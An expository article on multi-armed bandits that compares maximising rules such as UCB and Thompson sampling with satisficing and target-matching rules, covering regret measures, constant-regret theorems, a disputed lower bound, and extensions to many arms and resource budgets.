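# Multi-armed bandits as a testbed for comparing maximising and aspiration-based decision rules

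## The bandit problem and the rules compared in it

A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round an agent picks one option, or arm, from a fixed set and receives a random reward. Each arm has its own average reward, which the agent does not know at the start and can learn about only by trying the arm. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because the agent is like a gambler choosing among machines with different hidden odds. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952, and researchers have since used it to model problems such as clinical trials, network routing and the choice of advertisements.

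Most of this work assumes that the agent tries to get as much reward as it can, and a decision rule with that goal is called a maximising rule. In a smaller literature, the agent instead has an aspiration level, which is the amount of reward it aims for. Some aspiration-based rules aim for at least that amount, while others aim for exactly that amount on average. Because a bandit is simple, researchers can run maximising and aspiration-based rules on the same arms and see how the difference in goal affects behaviour.

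### Arms, rounds and regret

The standard version, the stochastic bandit, has K arms and T rounds. Each play of arm i gives a reward drawn at random from a fixed distribution with mean μᵢ. Playing an arm doesn't change any arm's distribution. Suppose there are three arms, with means 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each play gives either 1 (a win) or 0, so each arm's mean is its chance of a win. Someone who knew the means and wanted the most reward would play the 0.8 arm every time and could expect 800 wins in 1,000 rounds.

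An agent without that knowledge can get stuck on the worst arm. Suppose it tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the best average so far. About one time in forty, the 0.3 arm wins on its first play and the other two lose. The agent then plays the 0.3 arm for ever, because that arm's average can no longer fall to zero, while the averages of the 0.6 and 0.8 arms stay at zero because they are never played again. To avoid this, the agent has to explore, which means playing arms that look worse but about which it knows little. In those rounds it does not exploit what it already knows, and every bandit rule is a way of settling this conflict.

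The usual measure of how well a rule settles it is regret, the total shortfall of the chosen arms' means from the mean of the best arm. Writing μ* for the best mean and Aₜ for the arm played in round t:

standard regret = Σₜ [μ* − μ(Aₜ)], summed over the T rounds

The sum uses the arms' means rather than the rewards actually received, so it excludes luck in the rewards. The same quantity can also be added up arm by arm. Each arm has a gap Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, and the expected regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the expected number of plays. In the three-arm problem, each play of the 0.3 arm adds 0.5 to the regret, each play of the 0.6 arm adds 0.2, and each play of the 0.8 arm adds nothing. The agent cannot calculate its own regret, because it does not know μ*. As Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) point out in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, only an omniscient observer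 could do so, and the concept is a tool for analysing rules from outside.

### Three maximising rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest of the common rules. In each round the agent plays the arm with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε, and picks an arm at random with probability ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. The agent therefore keeps trying every arm, so an unlucky start does no lasting harm. However, it never stops exploring. A random pick among the three arms loses about 0.23 on average, so with ε = 0.1 the agent still loses about 23 per 1,000 rounds long after it has found the best arm. Some variants shrink ε over time to reduce this loss.

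The upper confidence bound method, UCB for short, directs exploration towards the arms about which the agent knows least. After playing each arm once, the agent gives every arm a score made of its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, plays the arm with the highest score, and updates. In the version that Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, use, the bonus for an arm that the agent has played n times before round t is

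√(2 · log f(t) / n), with f(t) = 1 + t · (log t)²

Suppose an agent has played one arm 100 times, with an average reward of 0.7, and another arm 10 times, with an average of 0.5. In the next round the bonuses are about 0.40 and 1.25, which gives scores of 1.10 and 1.75, so the agent plays the arm with the lower average. A score can exceed 1 even if no reward does, because scores are used only to rank the arms. Each further play shrinks that arm's bonus. The logarithm makes an arm's bonus grow slowly while the arm is not being played, so the agent eventually returns to every arm, though less and less often.

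Thompson sampling reaches a similar balance through random draws instead of a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each arm's mean reward. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution using the reward. It therefore plays each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given the data so far. An arm with few plays has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is played again. Once there is clear evidence that an arm is poor, its draws are rarely the highest.

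All three rules aim at the best arm, and none of them has any notion of an arm that is good enough.

### Simon's satisficing

That notion comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people calculate this way in choices of any complexity. He proposed giving outcomes only two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, divided at what psychologists already called the aspiration level. His example is a person selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory.

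Simon gave two reasons why a seller might treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though a rational seller would seem to prefer the larger. First, offers may come one at a time, and a seller who has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next needs an acceptance price rather than a ranking. Second, extra money beyond a certain point may be worth so little to him that the two-valued scale is a fair approximation of his real preferences. Looking for a satisfactory option also requires less information, because the decision-maker needs to study only the few options that might qualify. In two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves allow roughly a septillion (10²⁴) legal variations, Simon found that looking only for clearly won positions left fewer than 100 to examine.

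In 1956, Simon introduced the word "satisficing", which Reverdy and colleagues explain as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a mathematical model of an animal foraging for food. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reduce Simon's proposal to a search and an aspiration level that the agent may adjust as it goes. They find that the research has since split into two traditions. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising in the tradition where the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, but it can beat more elaborate methods in the one where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance or compute the best choice.

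A bandit fits neither tradition neatly. The agent knows its arms and the kinds of reward they give but not the probabilities. Artinger and colleagues call this situation ambiguity and still count it as a well-defined problem, so bandits do not reproduce the conditions under which defenders of satisficing make their strongest claims for it. Bandits do add a difficulty, because the player has to infer from noisy rewards whether an arm is good enough, whereas the house seller can compare an offer directly with his price. One win from the 0.3 arm gives almost no information about whether its mean is above 0.5.

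### Three goals under one name

Researchers who brought satisficing into bandits have attached the word, or close relatives of it, to three different goals.

One goal is to reach a threshold. The agent has a fixed level S and accepts any arm whose mean is at least S. Michel and colleagues give the example of a radio device that picks among channels and needs only a certain quality of reception. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, mention a cloud service operator who must answer at least 99% of requests within a set time, and retailers who aim to stay in stock 90 to 95% of the time. In such cases a contract or business target sets the threshold, and the agent knows it before the first round.

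The threshold can apply to an arm's mean reward or to each single reward, and Reverdy and colleagues treat both cases. For an animal that makes many small foraging decisions in a day, a sufficient mean is enough, since the food adds up. When each reward has to suffice by itself, they compare arms by how often their rewards meet the threshold. Feng and colleagues observe that maximising this frequency is close to an ordinary bandit problem, with the probability of meeting the threshold in place of the mean reward. In the three-arm problem, rewards are 0 or 1, so a single reward meets a threshold of 0.5 exactly when it is a win. An agent that wants to meet the threshold as often as possible therefore has to look for the 0.8 arm, as a maximiser does. If the threshold applies to the mean instead, the 0.6 arm is also good enough.

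Another goal is to settle for an arm that is close enough to the best one, because finding the best takes too long. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates this with a very large number K of arms. Each arm pays a fixed amount without noise, and the agent initially regards that amount as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. No method can have more than a t/K chance of finding the best arm within t rounds. Thompson sampling does poorly because, with so many untried arms, there is nearly always one that might be better, so it tries a new arm in almost every round. An agent that stops at the first arm paying at least 1 − ε needs about 1/ε tries, which for ε = 0.05 is about twenty, whether there are ten thousand arms or ten million.

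A threshold and a tolerance below the best arm can accept the same arms, but adding an arm can make their choices differ. With the three arms, a threshold of 0.5 accepts the 0.6 and 0.8 arms, and so does a tolerance of 0.25 below the best. Adding a fourth arm with mean 0.95 raises the tolerance rule's cutoff from 0.55 to 0.7, which excludes the 0.6 arm, while the threshold rule accepts the new arm and still accepts the other two. An agent with a tolerance also has to estimate how good the best arm could be, whereas an agent with a threshold doesn't need to once it has found an arm that passes.

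The remaining goal is to match a set return in expectation. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, an account of a research internship supervised by Jobst Heitzig, introduces agents that do this and calls them "ℵ-aspiring", after the Hebrew letter aleph, which stands for the target. Such an agent aims for an expected return equal to ℵ, so exceeding the target is as much a failure as falling short. The motive is a worry that maximising a reward may do harm when the reward is a poor measure of what people want. A threshold rule doesn't prevent this, since an agent that maximises also clears the threshold. The target applies to the average over many trials. The agent does not try to raise the probability of getting exactly ℵ, as the account explains in reply to a reader.

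Where no arm has exactly the right mean, the agent in *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* mixes two: the arm closest above the target and the arm closest below it, with probabilities that make the average come out right. The target also has a relative form, a number λ between 0 and 1 that places it between the worst and the best expected value available:

ℵ = worst + λ · (best − worst)

The agent maximises when λ = 1 and minimises when λ = 0, and λ can take any value in between. Hitting the target that λ sets is harder when the agent does not know the action values and has to learn, as the gridworld experiments with these rules show.

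Knowing that a rule uses an aspiration level does not tell us which of these goals it serves, or even whether it differs from maximising in the long run. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* analyses an agent that faces a bandit and keeps adjusting its aspiration level. The agent nearly always sets the level to an average of the old level and the best average performance so far, but infinitely often it sets the level somewhat above that best performance. Although the agent knows nothing about the payoff distributions, this rule leads it, in the limit, to choose only arms that maximise expected utility.

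### Satisficing regret

For the threshold goal, standard regret is the wrong measure, since it charges the agent 0.2 for every play of an arm that fully meets its needs. Feng and colleagues use satisficing regret, which replaces the best mean by the threshold and counts only shortfalls:

satisficing regret = Σₜ max{S − μ(Aₜ), 0}

With S = 0.5, a play of the 0.3 arm counts as a shortfall of 0.2, and plays of the other two arms count as zero. Feng and colleagues stress that a round on the 0.8 arm cannot make up for a round on the 0.3 arm, because the aim is a satisfactory arm in every round, not a satisfactory total at the end. If surpluses could offset shortfalls, any ordinary bandit rule would reach a satisfactory total given enough time, which would make the problem pointless.

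Three further terms describe how hard a problem is by this measure. A problem is realizable if at least one arm meets the threshold. If none does, every round adds to the satisficing regret, whatever the rule. The satisficing gap is the distance from the threshold down to the best arm that fails it, and the exceeding gap is the distance from the threshold up to the best arm. In the three-arm problem with S = 0.5, the satisficing gap is 0.2 and the exceeding gap is 0.3. A small satisficing gap means some bad arm is hard to tell from a good one, and a small exceeding gap means even the best arm only narrowly meets the threshold.

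The formula causes a problem when agents choose at random. Michel and colleagues put the average inside the maximum, so they first take the expected mean of the arm played in a round and then calculate how far it falls short of S. Taken literally, this gives no satisficing regret to an agent that mixes the 0.3 and 0.6 arms to average exactly 0.5, although the agent often plays an arm that fails. Their proofs, however, multiply the expected number of plays of each failing arm by its shortfall, so each of those plays adds to the regret. Feng and colleagues take the shortfall first and then average, as does *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026), which deals with bandits in which plays use up limited resources. The order makes no difference for a rule that settles on one arm, but it determines whether a target-matching rule, which mixes arms on purpose, has a perfect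 score.

Russo and Van Roy use "satisficing regret" for a different quantity. It compares each reward with the best mean minus a tolerance D, discounts later rounds, and has no cut-off at zero, so surpluses offset shortfalls. It differs from standard regret with the same discounting only by a constant that depends on D and the discount rate, not on the rule. The two measures therefore always rank rules in the same order, and a rule that does well on this version need not do well on the one with the cut-off.

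### Why researchers make the comparison in bandits

Michel and colleagues call the bandit the simplest setting in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. That simplicity helps in several ways when comparing goals.

The experimenter sets the arms' mean rewards and therefore knows them. Calculating either kind of regret requires these means, as does checking whether a target-matching agent hit its target. Outside a simulation, researchers usually don't know the best available option, so they cannot measure how far a rule fell short of it.

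Each round also takes only a few random draws to simulate, so researchers can repeat an experiment thousands of times to separate the effect of the rule from luck. Feng and colleagues cite a result of Fan and Glynn that UCB and Thompson sampling, despite performing well on average, have a probability of at least the order of 1/T of ending with regret proportional to T, the number of rounds. A handful of runs would most likely miss such failures.

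Rules can also be compared with proved limits. Lai and Robbins showed that any rule that does well across a whole class of bandits must keep playing every inferior arm, and that the number of these plays grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. For normally distributed rewards with the same variance σ² on every arm, Reverdy and colleagues give the long-run minimum over T rounds as (2σ²/Δ²) · log T plays of an arm with gap Δ. If the three arms had such rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, each tenfold increase in the number of rounds would require about 29 more plays of the 0.6 arm and about 5 more of the 0.3 arm. An arm closer to the best takes more plays to rule out. Because the limit comes from the problem rather than a particular algorithm, it helps distinguish a poor rule from a hard task. It also hints at how many plays a satisficing agent might save,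 because the 29 plays serve to distinguish 0.6 from 0.8, which an agent with a threshold of 0.5 does not need to do.

Finally, an action in a bandit has no later consequences beyond what the agent learns from it. The next round offers the same arms with the same means. If two rules behave differently on the same arms, the difference comes from the rules or from chance, which repetition averages out, and not from the agents facing different situations. For target-matching rules, *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* notes that where actions affect only the reward, the expected return increases linearly with λ, so anyone who knows the worst and best values can calculate which λ gives which return. This can fail when actions influence what comes next, which is one reason why bandit results do not automatically carry over to longer tasks.

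### One bandit under several measures

The three-arm problem shows how much the comparison depends on the measure. The means are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 as before, and the aspiration level is 0.5. Assume for now that every agent knows the means, so none has to explore.

The maximising agent plays the 0.8 arm. The satisficing agent accepts either the 0.6 or the 0.8 arm and has no preference between them; we assume it settles on the 0.6 arm. The target-matching agent aims for a mean of 0.5, which no arm offers, so it mixes the nearest arms on either side. It plays the 0.6 arm two thirds of the time and the 0.3 arm one third, since ⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.5. Its relative aspiration is λ = (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. The table gives the expected results over 1,000 rounds, including those for a careless maximiser that plays the 0.8 arm in nine rounds out of ten and the 0.3 arm in the tenth.

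| Way of playing | Standard regret | Satisficing regret | Distance from an expected total of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 0.8 arm | 0 | 0 | 300 above |
| Always the 0.6 arm | 200 | 0 | 100 above |
| The 0.6 arm ⅔ of the time, the 0.3 arm ⅓ | 300 | about 67 | 0 |
| The 0.8 arm 9 times in 10, the 0.3 arm once | 50 | 20 | 250 above |

The target-matching agent has the highest regret on both measures, yet it is the only agent that meets its own goal, which it does exactly in expectation. With rewards of 0 or 1, its total in a single run of 1,000 rounds will typically be within about 16 of 500. The careless maximiser does better than the agent that always plays the 0.6 arm on standard regret (50 against 200), but worse on satisficing regret (20 against 0). Reporting only one of these measures therefore does much to determine which agent appears better.

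The mixture in the third row is not the only one with a mean of 0.5. Playing the 0.8 arm 40% of the time and the 0.3 arm 60% also gives 0.5, and the standard regret is again 300, as it is for any mixture with that mean. But the satisficing regret rises from about 67 to 120, because the agent spends more rounds on the arm that fails the threshold. Agents that hit the same target can therefore differ in satisficing regret, even though none of them tries to minimise it.

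When the means are known, the satisficing agent and the flawless maximiser in the first row both have zero satisficing regret. On this measure, a satisficing rule can do better than a competent maximising rule only by spending fewer rounds on bad arms while it learns which arms are good. Whether it does so, and by how much, depends on what an agent can infer from noisy rewards about how the unknown means compare with the known threshold.

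## What can be proved about reaching a fixed threshold

An agent that maximises reward can never stop exploring. Lai and Robbins proved that if rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a good maximising rule must in the long run play an arm whose mean is a gap Δ below the best arm's at least (2σ²/Δ²) · log T times in T rounds. If the arms with means 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 have a standard deviation of 1, the 0.6 arm has a gap of 0.2, and the formula gives about 345 plays of it in 1,000 rounds and about 691 in a million. The formula holds only as T grows, so the figure for 1,000 rounds is an illustration and not a strict minimum.

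The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an arm too early. Suppose the agent plays the 0.6 arm n times and then drops it permanently. An arm with a mean just above 0.8 could have produced the same low rewards, with a probability that shrinks roughly as exp(−nΔ²/2σ²). If the arm's mean were in fact above 0.8, the agent would lose an amount of reward proportional to T by dropping it. To keep the expected loss small, the agent has to reduce the probability of this mistake to about 1/T, which takes about (2σ²/Δ²) · log T plays.

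With a threshold of S = 0.5, playing the 0.6 arm adds no satisficing regret. But a maximising agent must also keep playing the 0.3 arm, at least 8 · log T times, and each of those plays falls 0.2 short of the threshold. Its satisficing regret therefore grows at least as fast as 1.6 · log T, which is about 11 after 1,000 rounds and 22 after a million. Michel and colleagues point out that UCB keeps accumulating satisficing regret in this way even when some arms meet the threshold.

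### Eight versions of the problem

Reverdy and colleagues were among the first to ask how the limit changes for an agent that seeks only a good enough reward. They defined eight objectives by combining three two-way choices. The threshold can apply to an arm's mean or to each single reward. It can lie above the second-best arm, so that only the best arm passes, or at or below it, so that several do. The agent can require certainty that its arm passes or accept a confidence of 1 − δ. If it accepts 1 − δ, playing a failing arm counts as regret only while its confidence that the arm passes is no higher than 1 − δ.

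For thresholds on the mean, they reached the following conclusions.

| Position of the threshold | What the agent wants | Does their method use the threshold? | Growth of regret they derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the second-best arm | Certainty | No | At least logarithmic |
| Above the second-best arm | Confidence 1 − δ | No | Bounded |
| At or below the second-best arm | Certainty | Yes | At least logarithmic |
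| At or below the second-best arm | Confidence 1 − δ | Yes | Bounded |

The four objectives for single rewards correspond to those for mean rewards. The agent counts a reward as a success if it reaches a level M, and an arm is good enough if its success rate reaches a second threshold. For Gaussian rewards, ranking the arms by success rate is the same as ranking them by (mean − M) / standard deviation, so the results for means also apply here. However, the arm with the highest success rate may not have the highest mean. With M = 0.5, an arm with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1 succeeds 62% of the time, while an arm with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 succeeds 69% of the time.

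For the lower two rows, Reverdy and colleagues propose methods that give each arm an optimistic score, much like UCB, and play any arm whose score reaches the threshold. If the agent requires certainty, the bonus for uncertainty keeps growing with time. A failing arm's score can therefore repeatedly return to the threshold, and the proved bound on its plays grows logarithmically with time. If the agent accepts a confidence of 1 − δ, the bonus depends on δ and not on time. For σ = 1, a shortfall of 0.2 and δ = 5%, at most about 454 plays of the failing arm count as regret, however long the task lasts.

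However, part of that improvement comes from the definition. If every play of a failing arm counts, an agent that settles permanently on one arm, with a 5% chance that it is the 0.3 arm, loses an average of 0.01 per round indefinitely. Michel and colleagues make the same objection to any plan that explores first and then commits, because a small but fixed chance of error makes regret grow in proportion to T. The harder question is whether an agent can keep its total shortfall bounded when every play of a failing arm counts.

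### Why constant regret is possible

Michel and colleagues show that it can, using a very simple rule called Simple-Sat. The agent first plays each arm once. After that, it plays the arm with the highest average reward so far if that average is at least the threshold S, and otherwise picks an arm at random.

This rule is almost the same as the greedy rule that gets stuck on the 0.3 arm after a lucky first win, but here the threshold makes the agent leave. As the agent keeps playing the 0.3 arm, the arm's average reward drifts towards 0.3 and eventually drops below the threshold of 0.5, so the agent tries the other arms again.

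The proof counts the ways in which the agent can play a failing arm i, besides the one compulsory play at the start.

In some rounds the arm's average is misleadingly high. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, or anything less variable, the probability that the average after n plays exceeds the true mean by at least S − μᵢ is at most exp(−n(S − μᵢ)²/2). Over all n, these probabilities add up to at most 2/(S − μᵢ)².

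In other rounds every average is below S, including that of the best arm. Such a round is a false alarm, because the best arm's true mean is above S. The agent then picks at random, so on average it plays the failing arm as often as the best arm. Each play of the best arm adds a reward to its average, and the chance that this average is still below S shrinks exponentially with the number of plays. The expected number of false alarms that lead to a play of the best arm is therefore at most 2/(μ* − S)², and the same bound holds for the expected number that lead to a play of the failing arm.

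Multiplying the expected plays by the shortfall of each failing arm gives

satisficing regret ≤ Σᵢ (S − μᵢ) · [1 + 2/(S − μᵢ)² + 2/(μ* − S)²], summed over the failing arms.

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, T. For the three Gaussian arms with S = 0.5, it is about 73 plays of the 0.3 arm and a satisficing regret of about 14.6.

A constant bound is not always small. The maximising agent's long-run minimum regret, 1.6 · log T, reaches the constant bound of 14.6 only after roughly 9,000 rounds. This compares an upper bound for one rule with a lower bound for others, and actual regret may be far from either. The theorem therefore shows what happens eventually, but not which rule does better in a task of ordinary length.

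A satisficing agent still has to explore every arm. Michel and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that, in the worst case, any algorithm incurs regret of order 1/(S − μᵢ) for each arm whose mean μᵢ is below the threshold S. However, the amount of exploration no longer grows with T.

### The conflicting lower bound

The constant bound contradicts the third row of the table, where Reverdy and colleagues derived a regret that must grow at least logarithmically. They state that their agent knows the threshold and that their method relies on it, so the two results cover the same agent and one of them must be wrong. The top row doesn't conflict with the constant bound, because the agent there looks for the best arm without using the threshold, and the Lai–Robbins limit therefore applies.

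The mistake is in the lower bound. Its proof borrows a theorem about a different problem, in which the agent has no threshold and must find the k best arms while playing k arms at once in every round. With k = 2, that agent must keep checking whether the 0.3 arm might be better than the 0.6 arm. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 that is already playing the 0.8 arm does not need to check this. Michel and colleagues identify this as the flaw, since one good arm is enough to reach the threshold. They add that a set of corrections to the original paper, published in 2021, does not mention it.

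Earlier, in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) studied agents with several kinds of reward ranked by priority. They showed that a version of their algorithm has bounded regret on the problem in the third row. They also describe older work on maximising agents, whose standard regret can stay bounded if the agent knows in advance the mean of the best arm, or a value that separates the best arm from the rest.

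A satisficing agent avoids logarithmic growth in regret because it has a fixed number to test each arm against, and a maximiser with the right number avoids it too. In practice, a maximiser rarely has that number because it depends on the arms' unknown payoffs, whereas a satisficing agent's threshold comes from its own needs.

### SAT-UCB

Simple-Sat has an obvious weakness. If no arm reaches the threshold, the averages will eventually all stay below S and the agent will pick at random for ever. Michel and colleagues designed a second rule, SAT-UCB, for an agent that doesn't know whether its threshold is reachable. After playing each arm once, the agent does the following in every round:

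1. If any arm's average is at least S, it plays one of those arms.
2. If none is, but some arms have a UCB score of at least S, it picks one of those arms at random.
3. If even the UCB scores are all below S, it plays the arm with the highest score, as ordinary UCB does.

The middle step is for arms that look inadequate but that the agent knows too little about to be sure. The argument about false alarms still holds when the agent picks among them at random, because the best arm gets at least as many chances as a failing one. The remaining risk is that the best arm's UCB score falls below S, but the bonus is large enough to keep the expected number of such rounds finite.

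In the realizable case, the bound on SAT-UCB's satisficing regret has the same form as Simple-Sat's, with 7 in place of the last 2. For the three Gaussian arms, the bound is about 26. If no arm exceeds the threshold, SAT-UCB has logarithmic standard regret. Its leading term, Σᵢ (2/Δᵢ) · log T, equals the Lai–Robbins minimum for Gaussian arms with a standard deviation of 1, so trying for an impossible threshold does not increase the leading term of the agent's long-run regret.

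Michel and colleagues also tried a simpler version, SAT-UCB+, which leaves out the random step and goes straight to ordinary UCB. It did better in their simulations, but they could not prove that its satisficing regret stays constant, and a reviewer had found an error in their earlier attempt at a proof.

The two guarantees use different measures and cover separate cases. When the threshold is reachable, SAT-UCB may settle on the 0.6 arm, and its standard regret then grows without limit.

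### SELECT and problems with many arms

The bounds for Simple-Sat and SAT-UCB contain the term 2/(S − μᵢ), which becomes very large when a failing arm is only just below the threshold. This may not matter with a handful of arms. But if the arms are prices on a continuous scale, and some earn enough while others don't, there will usually be prices that miss the threshold by an arbitrarily small amount. The satisficing gap is then zero, and the bound gives no finite limit. Feng and colleagues explain that an arm that falls short by a small amount δ takes about 1/δ² plays to reject, which adds up to a total shortfall of about 1/δ.

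The SELECT algorithm avoids the problem by not trying to reject every bad arm. It works in stages and uses an ordinary maximising algorithm, such as UCB or Thompson sampling, to find candidates. In each stage, the agent first runs the maximising algorithm for a while and picks one arm at random from its record of plays. A good maximising algorithm mostly plays good arms, so the pick is probably good. The agent then plays this candidate a fixed number of times to collect data, and keeps playing it for as long as the arm's lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of its mean, is at least S. When the bound drops below S, the agent starts a new, longer stage.

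For a finite number of arms, the first two parts of stage i last 4ⁱ plays each, and the lower confidence bound after n plays of the candidate is

average − √(4 · log n / n).

With the three win-or-lose arms and S = 0.5, no arm can pass in the first three stages, because even 64 wins in a row would give a lower bound of only 0.49. In the fourth stage, after 256 plays, the 0.8 arm has a lower bound of about 0.51 if its average is accurate. The 0.6 arm reaches about the same bound only in the sixth stage, after 4,096 plays. The test therefore rejects arms that are good enough but not clearly so. This does not increase satisficing regret, because playing those arms adds none. Arms below the threshold fail almost at once, however small their shortfall, which is why the bound does not depend on the satisficing gap.

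The forced plays keep the agent from rejecting good arms too early. If it applied the test after only a few plays, the uncertainty would be so large that nearly every candidate would fail, and the agent would keep going back to the search, which loses reward.

Total satisficing regret stays finite because the agent is increasingly unlikely to reach the later, longer stages. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each stage that runs produces about twice as much satisficing regret as the one before. But once the stages are long enough to detect the exceeding gap, the chance that the agent needs another one is at most a quarter, so each further stage adds at most about half as much expected regret as the last. For K arms, Feng and colleagues prove that satisficing regret in the realizable case is at most of order K / (exceeding gap), up to logarithmic factors that don't involve T. A second bound of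 order √(KT) applies when the gap is so small that the first bound is too large to be useful within the time available.

If the threshold is out of reach, SELECT keeps the standard regret guarantee of the algorithm it uses for the search, up to logarithmic factors. For K arms this is of order √(KT). SAT-UCB's logarithmic bound is stronger for a fixed bandit in the long run, so SELECT's advantage is mainly that it applies to more kinds of problem. Feng and colleagues obtain constant bounds for concave rewards, which rise to a single peak or plateau and then fall, and for Lipschitz rewards, which can't change faster than a known rate as the choice changes. With d quantities to set, the Lipschitz bound grows as the exceeding gap to the power −(d + 1), so it rises steeply as the gap shrinks.

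### Which gap makes a problem hard

The exceeding gap can't be removed from the bound in the same way. Feng and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm and any small exceeding gap, there is a K-armed bandit with that gap on which the satisficing regret is at least of order K / (exceeding gap), provided the task is long enough. A bandit with one arm a distance g above the threshold and the other K − 1 arms g below it shows why. Telling an arm above the threshold from one below takes about 1/g² plays, and each play of an arm below adds g to the regret. There are nearly K such arms, so the total regret is about K/g.

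Michel and colleagues' lower bound depends instead on the satisficing gap. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples used in the proofs, because the older example sets the threshold at the best arm's mean, so the exceeding gap is zero. They also offer a variant for finite bandits, SELECT-BoBW (for "best of both worlds"), which stops the forced plays early if the candidate's upper confidence bound drops below S. Its regret is at most of order K divided by the larger of the two gaps, again up to logarithmic factors.

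A problem is therefore hard only when both gaps are small. The agent can learn easily if the best arm is well above the threshold or if all the failing arms are well below it. Learning is difficult when the threshold lies among many similar arms, with none far above it.

### The risk of an unlucky run

All these bounds concern averages over many runs, which can hide rare runs with very large regret. Feng and colleagues call an algorithm's regret light-tailed if the probability of a regret above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^ζ), up to constants, for some positive ζ. They cite a proof by Simchi-Levi and colleagues that any algorithm with light-tailed standard regret must have an expected regret that grows as a power of T, which is much faster than logarithmic growth.

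An algorithm can avoid this choice under satisficing regret. Feng and colleagues modify SELECT into SELECT-LITE, which has both constant expected satisficing regret and a light tail whenever the threshold is reachable. SELECT-LITE uses wider confidence intervals, and its stages grow more slowly so that a run of bad luck doesn't lead straight to a very long one. The result holds even if the algorithm used for the search occasionally incurs very large regret.

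The difference arises partly because a satisficing agent that stays on an arm below the threshold gets more evidence against that arm each time it plays it. A maximising agent that wrongly gives up on the best arm can keep playing the second-best without getting any evidence of its error.

SELECT-LITE's protection comes with a weaker bound, and how much weaker depends on ζ. When the search uses UCB or Thompson sampling on a finite set of arms, SELECT's bound grows in proportion to 1 / (exceeding gap). For SELECT-LITE, that fraction is raised to a power of about 1.4 if ζ = 0.1 and about 3.9 if ζ = 0.4. The change is also less urgent than the term "heavy-tailed" suggests. Feng and colleagues prove that plain SELECT can have a satisficing regret of at least T/14 with a probability of at least ¼ · exp(−2(log T)²), which is about 10⁻⁴² at T = 1,000. This shows that SELECT fails the formal definition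 of a light tail, though the true probability could be much larger than this minimum, and SELECT-LITE had the thinner tail in their simulations.

### Limited budgets

In the results so far, the agent can play any arm as often as it likes. A later paper, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, extends SELECT to problems in which each play uses up a random amount of one or more resources, such as stock or computing time. If a resource runs out, the agent earns zero reward for the remaining rounds. The agent now chooses a mix of arms in each round, because the best use of a budget often requires a mix.

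When the threshold is reachable, an agent's satisficing regret can exceed its standard regret only if there is a budget. The paper gives an example in which the agent has a budget of T/2 units and each round can either do nothing or pull an arm that always pays 1 and uses one unit. Alternating between the two earns ½ per round on average, which is the most the budget allows, so the standard regret is zero. But with a threshold of S = ¼, each of the T/2 idle rounds falls short by ¼, so the satisficing regret is T/8, or 125 over 1,000 rounds.

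The score here depends on how the agent spreads its plays, because the paper measures the shortfall of each round's mix by the mean of that mix. If an agent tosses a coin in every round instead of alternating, it plays the arm equally often on average, but its mix has a mean of ½ and no shortfall while the budget lasts.

The coin-tossing agent may also run out of resources early. Random consumption can exceed its expected total by an amount of order √T, so even a mix that fits the budget on average can leave the agent without resources for a number of rounds that grows with T. The new algorithm, SELECTwK, therefore reserves about √T units of each resource at the start. In each stage it runs an existing budget-aware maximising algorithm on a proportional share of what is left, averages the mixes that algorithm chose, and adds a small chance of idling to lower consumption. It then checks that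 the lower confidence bound on the resulting mix's reward stays at or above S, and that the upper confidence bound on its use of each resource stays within the budget per round.

If the budget grows in proportion to T and some mix of arms meets the threshold within that budget, the satisficing regret is again constant. When the maximising algorithm has regret of order √T, the bound grows as 1 / (exceeding gap)², compared with 1 / (exceeding gap) without budgets. The bound improves to 1 / (exceeding gap) if the maximising algorithm spreads its rewards evenly over time, as several existing algorithms do. If the threshold is unreachable, SELECTwK has the same standard regret as the maximising algorithm, up to logarithmic factors.

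All of these constant bounds assume that the arms' means never change. The same paper cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) showing that constant satisficing regret may be impossible when the means change.

### Who sets the threshold, and what happens above it

Every theorem here takes S as given. Reverdy and colleagues call it a free parameter that the agent must specify, and the proofs don't help to choose it. A service contract may supply a value, but otherwise the choice can matter more than the algorithm. With S = 0.25 in the three-arm problem, an agent can play the 0.3 arm forever and have zero satisficing regret. With S = 0.9, no arm passes, and SAT-UCB ends up behaving like UCB, which is a maximising rule. Michel and colleagues leave open the question of a threshold that moves towards the best mean as the agent learns, but they expect that constant regret would then no longer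 be possible in every case.

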